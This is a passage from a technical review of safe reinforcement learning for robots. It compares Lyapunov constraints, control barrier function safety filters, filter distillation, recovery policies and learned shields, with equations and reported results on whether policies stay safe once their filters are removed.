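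Parameter projection changes the network itself by requiring each learning update to keep the parameters within the values that satisfy the budget condition. The algorithm cannot check every state, so it checks the average over states that the current policy visited. In principle, the finished network can run without further protection. But the average excludes states the agent never entered, so nothing in the method constrains what the network does there. The published pseudocode for parameter projection also does not rely on the parameters alone, because it ends each round by correcting the actions.

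Action projection leaves the network free to propose anything and puts a safety filter behind it, which Chow and colleagues call a safety layer. The executed action has to satisfy

(a − a_B) · g ≤ ε

where a is that action, a_B is the baseline's action, g is the rate at which predicted danger rises as the action changes, and ε is the allowance per step. Suppose the baseline would drive at 0.5 metres per second, the network proposes 1.0, danger rises by 0.2 for each metre per second, and the allowance is 0.04. The highest speed that satisfies the condition is 0.7, so the robot drives at 0.7.

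This layer has to stay on after training. Without it, the robot would drive at 1.0, and because of action aliasing, training may never have pushed the network to propose anything lower. Chow and colleagues report no test with the layer removed. The layer also gets g from a second network that learned to predict danger from the agent's own experience, so in a state unlike any in training, both the proposed action and the correction may be wrong.

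They compared both versions with unprotected learning and with the Lagrangian method on four simulated tasks. They added the protection to two learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, of which only DDPG can reuse data from older policies.

| Task | What adds 1 to the danger cost | Steps per episode | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-legged robot runs | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
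| A point moves in a circle | A step outside a strip | 65 | 7 |
| A point gathers apples | Hitting a bomb | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| A four-legged robot gathers apples | Hitting a bomb | Up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The Lyapunov methods soon brought the danger cost below the limit. Unprotected agents exceeded the limit, and the Lagrangian agents tended to hover around it. In many cases, action projection learned faster and broke the limit less than parameter projection. The Lagrangian method earned much more reward than the Lyapunov agents in one case, with DDPG on the circle task, but it also broke the limit more often there.

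These limits are generous. The running robot is allowed to go too fast in a quarter of its steps. The last task has only eight bombs, so a limit of 10 could matter only if hitting the same bomb counted more than once. Agents trained under such limits get plenty of experience of the states the limits cover, so these experiments show little about what happens when the limit is tight enough to prevent real disasters.

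In a second experiment, closer to a practical application, a wheeled robot had to drive to goals in a simulated office with a limit on the total force of its collisions, so it could touch a wall but not ram it. Every method, including the Lyapunov ones, ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the learned networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. The Lyapunov agents still reached their goals more often than the others. The agents were also tested in a building several times larger than the training environment, with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov agents still succeeded more often than the others and had fewer severe collisions.

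The researchers then tested the version with the safety layer on a real robot. It drove 500 metres through an office, avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way the simulated robot had not, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor, which the policy had not encountered in training. The wobble did no harm this time, but it shows that the robot could enter a state missing from its training data even with the safety layer on.

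### Ten examples in ten thousand episodes

Unlike a strict shield, a limit on expected danger lets some danger into the training data. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues show how to express the limit as the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. A designer might set the limit for a serious accident at one episode in 1,000. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent that reaches this limit has about 10 accidents to learn from, and an agent that stays below it has fewer.

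The formulas for coverage suggest that this helps a little. If episodes last 100 steps and each accident takes up one step, hazardous states make up 10 of 1,000,000 training steps. If the agent later spends 1% of its time in those states, the coverage coefficient C is at least 1,000. That is better than the infinite C under the cautious shield, but the learner needs 1,000 times as much data as with C = 1 to get the same guarantee.

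Ten accidents also cannot represent much variety. If there were 20 equally likely types of accident, the agent would probably miss about 12 of them. At one example per 1,000 episodes, collecting the 120 examples that the Pong blocker needed would take 120,000 episodes.

Close calls can be more frequent than disasters because the limit applies only to those that end badly. If the limit is 10 disasters in 10,000 episodes, an agent that fails to recover from one in 20 close calls can have 200 of them, while an agent that fails to recover from half can have only 20. An agent that is worse at recovering, and so needs more practice, therefore gets less of it.

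An agent that trains on random samples from a large store of data also seldom sees the rare examples. In their learning experiments on the grid, Chow and colleagues trained agents on random batches of 128 stored steps. If 10 of 1,000,000 stored steps were hazardous, only about one batch in 780 would contain any of them. The agent could easily forget what it had learned from those steps, as the Pong agent did.

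*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) reduces this problem by filling 20% of every batch with steps from unsafe states. In a batch of 128, that would be about 26 steps, so each of the 10 examples would appear two or three times. Repetition can keep an agent from forgetting a danger it has met, but it adds no new situations. Ten accidents are therefore probably enough for the agent to remember that a particular edge is dangerous, but too few for it to learn how to recover from many different positions near that edge.

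### A bolder policy at the border

Huh and Yang also studied how a Lyapunov constraint affects exploration. They wanted to map the safe set, meaning all states from which some policy can keep the probability of disaster below a tolerance α. At first, their algorithm treats every unvisited state as almost certainly unsafe and trains a policy to be as safe as possible. They noticed that such a policy "tends to confine an agent inside the current safe set". If the algorithm wrongly classifies a state as dangerous, the agent stays away from it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

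Huh and Yang solve this by training a second policy that instead maximizes the probability of disaster, up to the limit set by the Lyapunov constraint. They illustrate this with a row of five cells, of which the agent knows the first three to be safe. With a tolerance of 10%, the exploratory policy steps from the third cell into the unknown fourth cell with a probability of 10% and turns back otherwise. Even if the fourth cell meant certain disaster, the risk would stay within the tolerance. If the agent keeps returning safely, the algorithm adds the fourth cell to the safe set and explores from there.

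They compared three versions: ordinary learning that only minimises danger, learning with a Lyapunov constraint, and learning with both the constraint and the exploratory policy. All used a tolerance of 20%. In a simple task, the agent controlled the acceleration of an object on a line and had to keep its position and speed within bounds. Averaged over 20 runs, the version with the exploratory policy correctly identified 44% of the safe states, compared with 34% for ordinary learning. The advantage was greatest early on and then shrank, because the border of a larger safe set is harder to reach. The version with the exploratory policy also classified slightly more unsafe states as safe.

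In the other task, a robot arm with two joints had to keep its tip within a strip. Here the main benefit was that fewer unsafe states were mistaken for safe ones. Ordinary learning wrongly classified 7.3% of all states as safe, the Lyapunov constraint alone reduced this to 5.2%, and adding the exploratory policy reduced it to 4.1%. Huh and Yang attribute the improvement to data from states that the safe policy would rarely have visited. But the results varied widely over the 10 runs because the exploratory policy sometimes behaved much like the safe one.

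How boldly the agent explores depends on the tolerance. At 20%, up to 2,000 of 10,000 episodes may end in an unsafe state, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on most real machines. With a tolerance of one in 1,000, the agent in the row of cells would step into the unknown cell only once in 1,000 visits to the border. Huh and Yang used the extra data to map the safe set, not to train a policy for another task, so their results do not show whether exploring the border this way would help an agent handle its task better there.

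## Training a policy to do without its safety filter

The safety layer in the study by Chow and colleagues has to stay on after training. Researchers have since tried to train policies that behave safely after such a filter is removed. Much of this work uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach danger.

### A speed limit that tightens near the edge

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. In the version that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe, the controller has to satisfy a condition whose simplest form is

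dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 metres from the wall may approach it at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second.

If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second towards the wall, the filter reduces it to 1 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. At 0.1 metres from the wall, the limit drops to 0.2 metres per second. The distance to the wall can therefore shrink no faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero.

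In general, the filter executes the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposed one. It finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

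A Lyapunov function used in the same way would be stricter, because it would have to decrease all the time, so the system could never move outwards, even deep inside the safe region. The barrier condition lets the system move outwards as long as it slows down near the edge. A policy trained behind a barrier filter can therefore collect data close to danger, but only from slow approaches. For a robot with momentum, the filter keeps near-catastrophe states out of the data, such as moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second from 0.1 metres away.

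The condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. This makes −α · h positive, so the system has to move back towards safety. Ames and colleagues value this because noise or model errors can push a real system out of the safe set. The condition also lets engineers calculate a correction for states the system has never entered, and a method described below depends on this.

### Computing time, sensing and central control

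The filter needs computing time at every step, and that time grows quickly with the number of robots in a team. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) use one filter for the whole team, because whether one robot's action is safe depends on what its neighbours do. Three robots form 3 pairs that could collide, and twenty form 190. The filter's calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, a third of the time between two control steps. A policy running separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds at any team size.

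The joint filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action in one place before it can start, so it can't protect the robots if the radio link fails.

A third problem is sensing. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. A filter that relies on a wrong estimate permits the wrong actions. With α = 2, overestimating the distance to the wall by 0.2 metres raises the speed limit by 0.4 metres per second. A policy without a filter receives the same noisy measurements, but Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with noise can learn to act cautiously on them.

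Whether to keep the filter after training may depend on the robot's sensors. In *PAC-MAN* (2026), a humanoid learns to dodge balls. The policy can learn to respect the barrier during training, or a filter can enforce it during play if the robot has good enough information about the ball. One version of the barrier benefited from accurate ball data, while another remained effective with a fixed camera and no filter.

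Engineers can also save the computing time without giving up the constraint. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) build the barrier condition into the network, so its output satisfies the condition without a separate quadratic program. Their method still requires a valid barrier function.

### A reward for needing no correction

CBF-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a filter only during training, in simulation. To keep the filter fast, they consider a single constraint, such as the nearest obstacle, for which the quadratic program has an exact solution. If v is the velocity the policy proposes, a the direction in which h increases fastest (its gradient) and b = −αh, the filter executes v whenever a · v ≥ b. Otherwise it executes

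v + (b − a · v) · a / |a|²

For the robot 0.5 metres from the wall, a · v is −1.5 and b is −1, so the filter adds a velocity of 0.5 metres per second away from the wall.

The barrier condition is meant for continuous time, but a simulator moves in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error becomes negligible as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds short enough in practice.

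The filter alone would leave the policy no reason to propose safe actions. CBF-RL therefore adds a term to the reward:

min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|² / σ²) − 1

The first part is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and a larger breach makes it more negative. The second part penalises the filter's correction by at most 1. Both parts are zero if the filter has nothing to correct. In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues set σ to 0.5 and multiplied the term by 100. With those settings, the proposal of 1.5 metres per second would reduce the reward by about 113 points, while progress towards the goal adds at most 20 per step and a collision subtracts 1.

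In that task, an agent had to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained agents with the filter, the extra reward, both or neither, and then measured how often they reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
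| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the policy trained with the filter alone looks as good as the one that also had the reward, but it does worse than a policy trained without any protection once the filter is off. The shielded Snake agents showed the same pattern. The likely reason in both cases is that the unprotected agent hit obstacles during training and lost reward for it, while the agent behind the filter never did.

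The policy learns to do without the filter mainly because of the reward. Agents trained with the reward alone succeeded nearly as often as those trained with both the reward and the filter. The gap was 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test environments. Training with the filter mattered more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's movements. With these disturbances and no filter, the success rate was 91.7% for agents trained with both and 87.6% for those trained with the reward alone. That gap is probably too large to come from the choice of test environments, but the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs.

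The filter helped mainly during training, when agents that had it learned faster and avoided safety violations. This would be reason enough to use it for a robot that learns in the real world. In a simulator, where a crash does no damage, the reasons to use the filter are faster learning and the result with disturbances.

The best policy also failed more often without the filter, in 7.3% of environments compared with 1.0% with it.

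### Trials on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, they treated the robot as a disc moving across the floor and defined h as its distance to the nearest obstacle. When the operator's command would have steered the robot into an obstacle, it changed its speed and direction to avoid it.

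For stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs, so it judged them from the positions and movements of its joints. It climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 centimetres high and several concrete staircases outdoors. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier, but went up and down successfully with the CBF-RL policy.

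These trials show that the method can work on a complicated machine, but Yang and colleagues describe individual runs and give no failure rate. They also compare CBF-RL only with a policy that had neither the filter nor the extra reward, so the trials don't show which of the two helped on the stairs.

Other teams have adopted the approach. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid for tasks that involve pushing and pulling, then removes the filter and the extra reward for deployment. It states that the resulting policy does not inherit the barrier's guarantee. *DODGER* (2026) also uses a barrier to guide training and needs no filter afterwards, but it combines this guidance with direct interaction between the policy and its simulated surroundings.

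*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) notes that the exact formula in CBF-RL handles only one constraint at a time. In a narrow gap, a correction that moves the robot away from one obstacle may push it towards another. The paper offers a faster calculation for several constraints, which makes CBF-RL practical in more crowded environments.

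### How large the correction penalty has to be

A penalty for corrections doesn't always make a policy independent of its filter. Hamilton and colleagues tested this in a simulated spacecraft docking task. In the two-dimensional version, agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. Agents trained with a penalty succeeded in 73% with it on and 46% with it off. In the three-dimensional version, penalised agents did about as well with the filter (89%) as without it (92%). Whether an agent became dependent on the filter also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

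The penalty in the docking task was 0.001 for each step on which the monitor intervened, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty to future work.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty for filter corrections by a factor of 1,000. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight while a predictive filter corrected unsafe actions. The filter simulates the next 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds, and checks that the drone can still reach a region known to be safe. For each correction, the agent received the same squared-distance penalty that Markgraf and colleagues used, with weight w. Training episodes started only in states from which the filter could find a safe path.

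The researchers trained five agents for each value of w. The table shows the average return, which measures how closely the drone followed its path and cannot exceed 250:

| Penalty weight w | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of w = 1 gave the best results with the filter on, but a drone trained with that weight could hardly follow the path once the filter was removed. A designer who tests only with the filter on would choose this weight and miss the problem. Raising w to 10 lowers the return with the filter by less than 2%, and the drone then keeps its average return when the filter is removed, although its results without the filter vary much more from flight to flight. The higher weight seems a worthwhile precaution even for a designer who intends to keep the filter.

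The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone could get a higher return by leaving that area. A high return therefore doesn't mean that the drone flew safely. All the policies violated the constraints without the filter, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

In principle, a perfect learner would never propose an action the filter has to correct, because it could avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that real policies may still propose actions that need correcting.

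The type of filter also matters. Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that make minimal corrections, such as barrier filters, with monitors that switch to a backup controller only at the last moment. Late switching gave agents more varied data and a better chance of doing without the monitor. But neither a penalty nor late switching can teach a policy anything about states that the filter keeps it from reaching.

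### Learning from the filter in states nobody visited

Gadipudi and colleagues address both sides of the problem. Their robots are discs that must cross a square arena without hitting each other, the walls or round obstacles. In the hardest layout, the robots start on a circle and each must reach the opposite side, so they all meet in the middle. During training, a joint barrier filter uses information about the whole scene to correct every robot's action. After training, each robot acts alone on what it can sense nearby.

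The researchers identify two reasons why simply removing the filter fails. Action aliasing leads a critic to overvalue unsafe proposals, and the training data contain no near-collision states.

To avoid overvaluing unsafe proposals, the method learns only from executed actions. It uses implicit Q-learning, an algorithm from offline reinforcement learning that never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the data:

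1. One network estimates the value of each executed action from its reward and the value of the state that followed.
2. Another estimates the value of each state from the executed actions there, leaning towards the better ones.
3. The policy imitates the executed actions, with far more weight on those that turned out better than the state's value. Steps on which the filter intervened count up to six times as much.

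Many other offline algorithms evaluate new actions that the policy would take next. With a filter in place, each of those actions would first have to pass through the filter's calculation, which Gadipudi and colleagues estimate would take about 3 seconds for every step of their simulation.

Imitating executed actions works only in states that occur in the data. To cover other states, the researchers use distillation, training a network to reproduce the output of another system. They invent positions for simulated robots, calculate what the filter would do there and train the policy to do the same. No robot has to enter those positions or carry out the actions, so training stays free of collisions. In the five-cell example, this would be like calculating that "right" is the only safe action in cell 1 and teaching it to a robot that has never been there.

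At each update, the method draws 256 states. In 40% of them, it moves robots to within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and points them towards it. Another 30% come from the training data unchanged, and the rest are recorded states with random shifts in position. For each state, a simple controller that heads for the goal and sidesteps obstacles proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns the corrected action.

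To test each part, Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of three robots among four obstacles and then removed the filter. They also ran the same policies, without further training, on teams of 16 robots with two obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes with at least one collision and the share of robots that reached their goal. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

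| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Executed actions with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions removes most of the collisions in the scenes the robots trained on, which suggests that aliasing was the larger problem there. With 16 robots, a crowd size absent from the training data, it makes no difference, and both methods without distillation collide in every episode.

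Distillation improves results in the crowded test the most, whichever algorithm it is combined with. The policy that only imitated the filter and never learned from reward had the fewest collisions with 16 robots, but fewer of its robots reached their goals. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the policy more effective but somewhat less safe. Giving distillation more weight can shift the balance toward safety. With 16 robots, doubling its weight cut collisions from 7.0% to 1.3% without reducing the number of goals reached, while reducing it to a fifth of the original raised collisions to 36%.

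### How it compares with CBF-RL

With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one or three robots. Policies that could see the whole arena collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut too close through narrow gaps, while the robots with local sensing waited.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested CBF-RL in the same arena. With a single robot that controlled its velocity directly, it did as well as their own method. With three robots, four obstacles and local sensing, collisions occurred in 4.7% of episodes when the robots controlled their velocity and in 44% when they controlled their acceleration. Few or none of the robots reached their goals.

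CBF-RL reached at most 13% of goals in these scenes even with the filter on, so the missing filter did not cause the low goal rate. In a crowd, every route passes close to something, so a penalty for approaching obstacles can discourage the robots from crossing at all. This is a weakness of the reward, but the comparison is not entirely fair to CBF-RL. Yang and colleagues designed it for single robots and used a different learning algorithm. Gadipudi and colleagues also tried only three penalty weights. The largest gave the fewest collisions, so an even larger one might have reduced them further.

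### From training loss to collision probability

Penalties don't guarantee how the policy will behave once the filter is off. Gadipudi and colleagues prove such a guarantee for distillation. Their proof starts from the distillation loss, which is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the filter's action in the sampled states. The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that controls its velocity directly and has only one obstacle to avoid.

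Suppose the policy's velocity differs from the filter's by 0.15 metres per second. The filter's velocity satisfies the barrier condition, so the policy can exceed the speed limit by at most that amount. This excess is ν. For two robots approaching each other, the bound is √2 times as large.

The excess speed then limits how far the robot can cross the edge of the safe set. If Δt is the length of a time step, the next value of h is at least

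(1 − α · Δt) · h − Δt · ν

If ν never exceeds 0.15 and α is 3, as in these experiments, h can never fall below −0.15 / 3 = −0.05 metres. Outside the safe set, the barrier condition requires the robot to move back towards it. At 5 centimetres past the edge, the required speed is 0.15 metres per second, so an error of 0.15 cancels the retreat and the robot stops. Small errors therefore don't add up over a long drive.

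The safe set ends 7.5 centimetres before the robot would touch an obstacle, so the robot cannot collide as long as ν stays below 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second in every state it visits.

Up to this point the argument needs no assumption about coverage, but it does need the excess speed in the states the robot actually visits. Training only controls the average over the sampled states. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore assume a finite coverage coefficient C, with the sampled states in the role of the training data. The probability of a collision with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

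C · E[ν²] / (α · ρ)²

where E[ν²] is the average squared excess speed over the sampled states and ρ is the margin of 0.075 metres. If C is infinite, the bound disappears.

The robot follows the same path with or without the filter until the policy chooses an action that breaks one of the filter's conditions.

The researchers checked each link on 75 trained policies, and all of the inequalities held. Since the inequalities are proved, this mainly confirms the calculations. A more informative result is that policies with a lower distillation loss tended to have fewer collisions. Across 21 policies for robots that control their velocity, the rank correlation between loss and collisions was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

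The bound itself is loose. For one of the better policies, trained with five robots and four obstacles, the typical excess speed in the sampled states was 0.05 metres per second. The measured C for obstacles and walls was at most 0.83. It can be below 1 because Gadipudi and colleagues measured it by comparing average squared excess speeds, and the invented states are harder than most states in an ordinary drive. The bound is then about

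0.83 × 0.05² / 0.225² ≈ 0.04

or 4% for each obstacle and each step. Added up over time, it passes 100% after 25 steps, which is little more than a second. In the tests, the policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes that could last up to 1,000 steps. The theorem is useful for explaining which quantities need to be small, but an engineer could not use this number to certify a robot.

Measuring C also poses a practical difficulty, because it requires switching the filter off. The researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes without a filter and recorded what it did. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot, where one would want the guarantee before removing the filter.

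### Known dynamics and well-chosen states

The method assumes that engineers know how the robots move. The theory is exact for robots that control their velocity. Real machines have momentum, so Gadipudi and colleagues also studied robots that control their acceleration. The bound then contains an extra term that can use up almost the whole safety margin, so for these robots the researchers rely on tests, including those in the table above and the tests on real drones described below.

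Some invented states are unrecoverable because the robot is too close to an obstacle and has too much momentum to stop. In these states, the filter chooses an action that violates the barrier condition as little as possible. The policy learns this action too, so it gets some practice in states that a strict shield would class as lost. Whether the action gives the best chance of avoiding a collision depends on how well the barrier condition measures danger.

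Distillation also requires a filter that is correct in states where nobody has tested it, because the policy copies the filter's mistakes too. Kushwaha and Biron fitted a drone filter to narrow data, and it had the wrong sign for one motor. A policy distilled from that filter would have learned the wrong correction and kept it after engineers removed the filter.

Someone also has to decide which dangerous states to invent. This is fairly simple for discs on a flat floor, since a state consists mainly of positions and speeds, but even there the sampling missed some. With 16 robots instead of five, a policy for robots that control their velocity had the same training loss, but its actions in the states it visited differed from the filter's about four times as much, and it collided in 16% of episodes. The sampling had placed small groups of robots close together but had not produced crowds like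 these. For a walking humanoid, an engineer would have to invent plausible combinations of joint angles, speeds and foot contacts, and most random combinations look nothing like an ordinary stumble.

The last test used small real quadrotors, flying at a fixed height around stacks of buckets. To make reality match the model, the researchers tracked the drones with cameras in the room, ran the flights at half speed relative to the scaled-down simulation, and had the policy treat each stack as almost twice as wide as it was. Without a filter at any point, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights. Two of these flights used five drones, although the policy had trained with three.

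The remaining flight was the only one through a tight row of obstacles. Two drones met in the central opening, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched. Gadipudi and colleagues traced the contact to the policy's commands, because the drones had followed them accurately.

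## Giving agents experience of near-disasters on purpose

Distillation teaches a policy how to respond in dangerous states that no agent has entered, but it needs a filter that can already supply the right response. Without one, some part of the system has to learn from dangerous experience, which can come from recorded accidents, simulation, or a few real risks that the designers accept. In most of these methods, the shield learns from that experience, while the task policy, which pursues the reward, gains little experience of danger.

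### A second policy for emergencies

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the agent in two. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when danger is close and tries to bring the robot back to safety. A network called a safety critic decides when to switch. It estimates the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[risk(s′, a′)]

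where c is 1 if s already breaks the safety rule and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The discount factor γ makes distant accidents count for less. With γ = 0.9, a certain collision three steps ahead gives a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over as early as 11 steps before a certain collision.

The critic and the recovery policy start learning from recorded violations before the robot begins its task. For navigation, the researchers placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it at the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the arm towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Deliberately causing accidents avoids the long wait for examples that the overseers faced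 in the Atari experiments.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation during training. In six simulated tasks, their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best one. Removing the recorded violations made it perform much worse, while switching off later updates to the critic and the recovery policy reduced performance much less. The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

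The task policy gains little from all this. When the recovery policy steps in, the method stores the task policy's proposed action with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced, and adds no penalty. In the five-cell example, this record makes "left" in cell 1 look as good as "right". The researchers stored the proposed action because the task policy rarely succeeded when they stored the executed one, as it never learned to connect its proposals with what followed. But this choice also makes the task policy poorly suited to working alone.

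In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually recognised the danger but the rescue failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could call a human supervisor when the critic detects danger. It also suggests that recognising a near-catastrophe state is easier than escaping from it. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did far better than one that reacted to the current state.

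### One accident per mistake

A shield can also start empty and grow with experience. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) keep a table of every state-action pair that has caused a catastrophe, and the agent may never repeat one. If the five-cell robot steps left from cell 1 and falls, the table blocks that action from then on, which is all the minimal shield does.

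Shperberg and colleagues call their assumptions strong. The environment must have separate, countable states, the table must fit in memory, and something must tell the agent which action caused the catastrophe. The last requirement is hard to meet outside a game. A car that enters a bend too fast may crash seconds later whatever the driver does, so the action to forbid is the one before the bend. They suggest finding that action by running a simulator backwards or relying on experts, as aviation does after accidents.

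The researchers tested the method on a grid where lava sometimes covers part of the route. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, and stepping into lava carried a penalty of 1,000. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the researchers made sure that the agent could not generalise from one to another. PPO mostly learned not to move without the table but found the best route with it, probably because it did not incur the same huge penalty repeatedly. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than with separate tables.

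The table cannot prevent a first mistake, and with 10²⁵ arrangements the agent can always make a new one. The table also leaves the task policy with little training on danger. The policy experiences each catastrophe at most once, and PPO discards its data after each update, so the lasting record of the accident is in the table. A neural network trained on the table could recognise similar dangers, but it might also allow a repeat of a mistake that the table would block. Shperberg and colleagues therefore suggest using the table and the network together.

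### Starting just short of failure

Simulated accidents can happen as often as the designer likes. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train a safety filter without a ready-made simulator. "Dyna-style" means that the agent learns a model of its environment from data and then practises in the model. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

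1. Train several networks on the recorded data to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. Train a filter inside the model until further training no longer helps it keep the simulated system safe for longer.
3. Train the task policy with the filter on, both in the model and in the real environment.
4. Add the new data to the recordings.

In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and moves any action on the wrong side to the nearest permitted one. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system stays safe and the model stays reliable. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. Another term in the reward discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary.

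Eisele and colleagues start many practice runs from states shortly before an earlier failure, because starting every run in an ordinary state would give the filter few close calls to learn from. For example, if a run failed at step 200 and the designers chose a window of 10 to 30 steps, the new runs would start from states between steps 170 and 190. The failure may be unavoidable from a later state, and an earlier state may not be dangerous yet. The window is meant to capture states that "can still be corrected", which are the near-catastrophe states that shields usually keep out of training. It is an estimate, because calculating the true point of no return is infeasible for most systems. Other runs start from ordinary states or from successful runs, so that the filter does not learn to block useful behaviour.

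The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range. The other used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. On the cart task, no training run had more than one failure. On both tasks, failures were at least 100 times rarer than with the comparison methods, although this count excludes any failures during initial data collection. Without the special starting states, the cart failed more often and earned slightly less reward. Dyna-SAuR earned less reward on both tasks than a similar algorithm with no protection.

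Only the filter trains near failure. The task policy trains with the filter on even inside the model, so it has no more chance to make a fatal mistake there than in the real environment. It loses reward in proportion to each correction, which may teach it to propose safer actions. The drone experiments with different penalty weights suggest that the penalty could make the policy independent of its filter only if it is large enough. Eisele and colleagues evaluate the policy and filter together.

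### Keeping old dangers in memory

As a task policy improves, dangerous states disappear from its recent data, and a network that trains only on recent data can forget them, as the Pong agent did. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps old unsafe and near-boundary steps in a large memory. Three networks learn from it: a safety critic, a backup policy that looks for the least harmful action, and a filter that corrects the task policy's proposed actions.

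The critic estimates the worst harm still to come if the system takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min Q(s′, a′) }

Here h(s) is the harm in the current state, positive for violations, and the minimum is over the next actions a′. For a humanoid robot near a person, h measures how far any part of the robot reaches into the space reserved for the person. Because Q measures how bad a violation will be, the filter can still compare actions when none of them is safe. A strict shield has no safe action to choose in these states, which lie outside the safe set.

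The memory also needs examples of good rescues, so the backup policy sometimes controls the system during training. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of these examples with an object on a line that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward was highest 2 units away. With the full method, every test from a recoverable start was safe. Without the backup policy's rescues in memory, the average safety rate over three training runs fell to 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Two perfect training runs and one with a safety rate of about 52% would produce these figures, so leaving out the rescues seems to make training unreliable rather than uniformly worse.

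The task policy is trained only on its own recent runs with the filter on, never on the backup policy's runs, and it learns only from the task reward. In this example, the reward encourages it to cross the boundary, and no penalty discourages it from proposing actions that would do so. Without the filter, the object would probably leave the safe region. The filter can be reused, though, since a new task policy trained behind the finished filter did about as well as the original.

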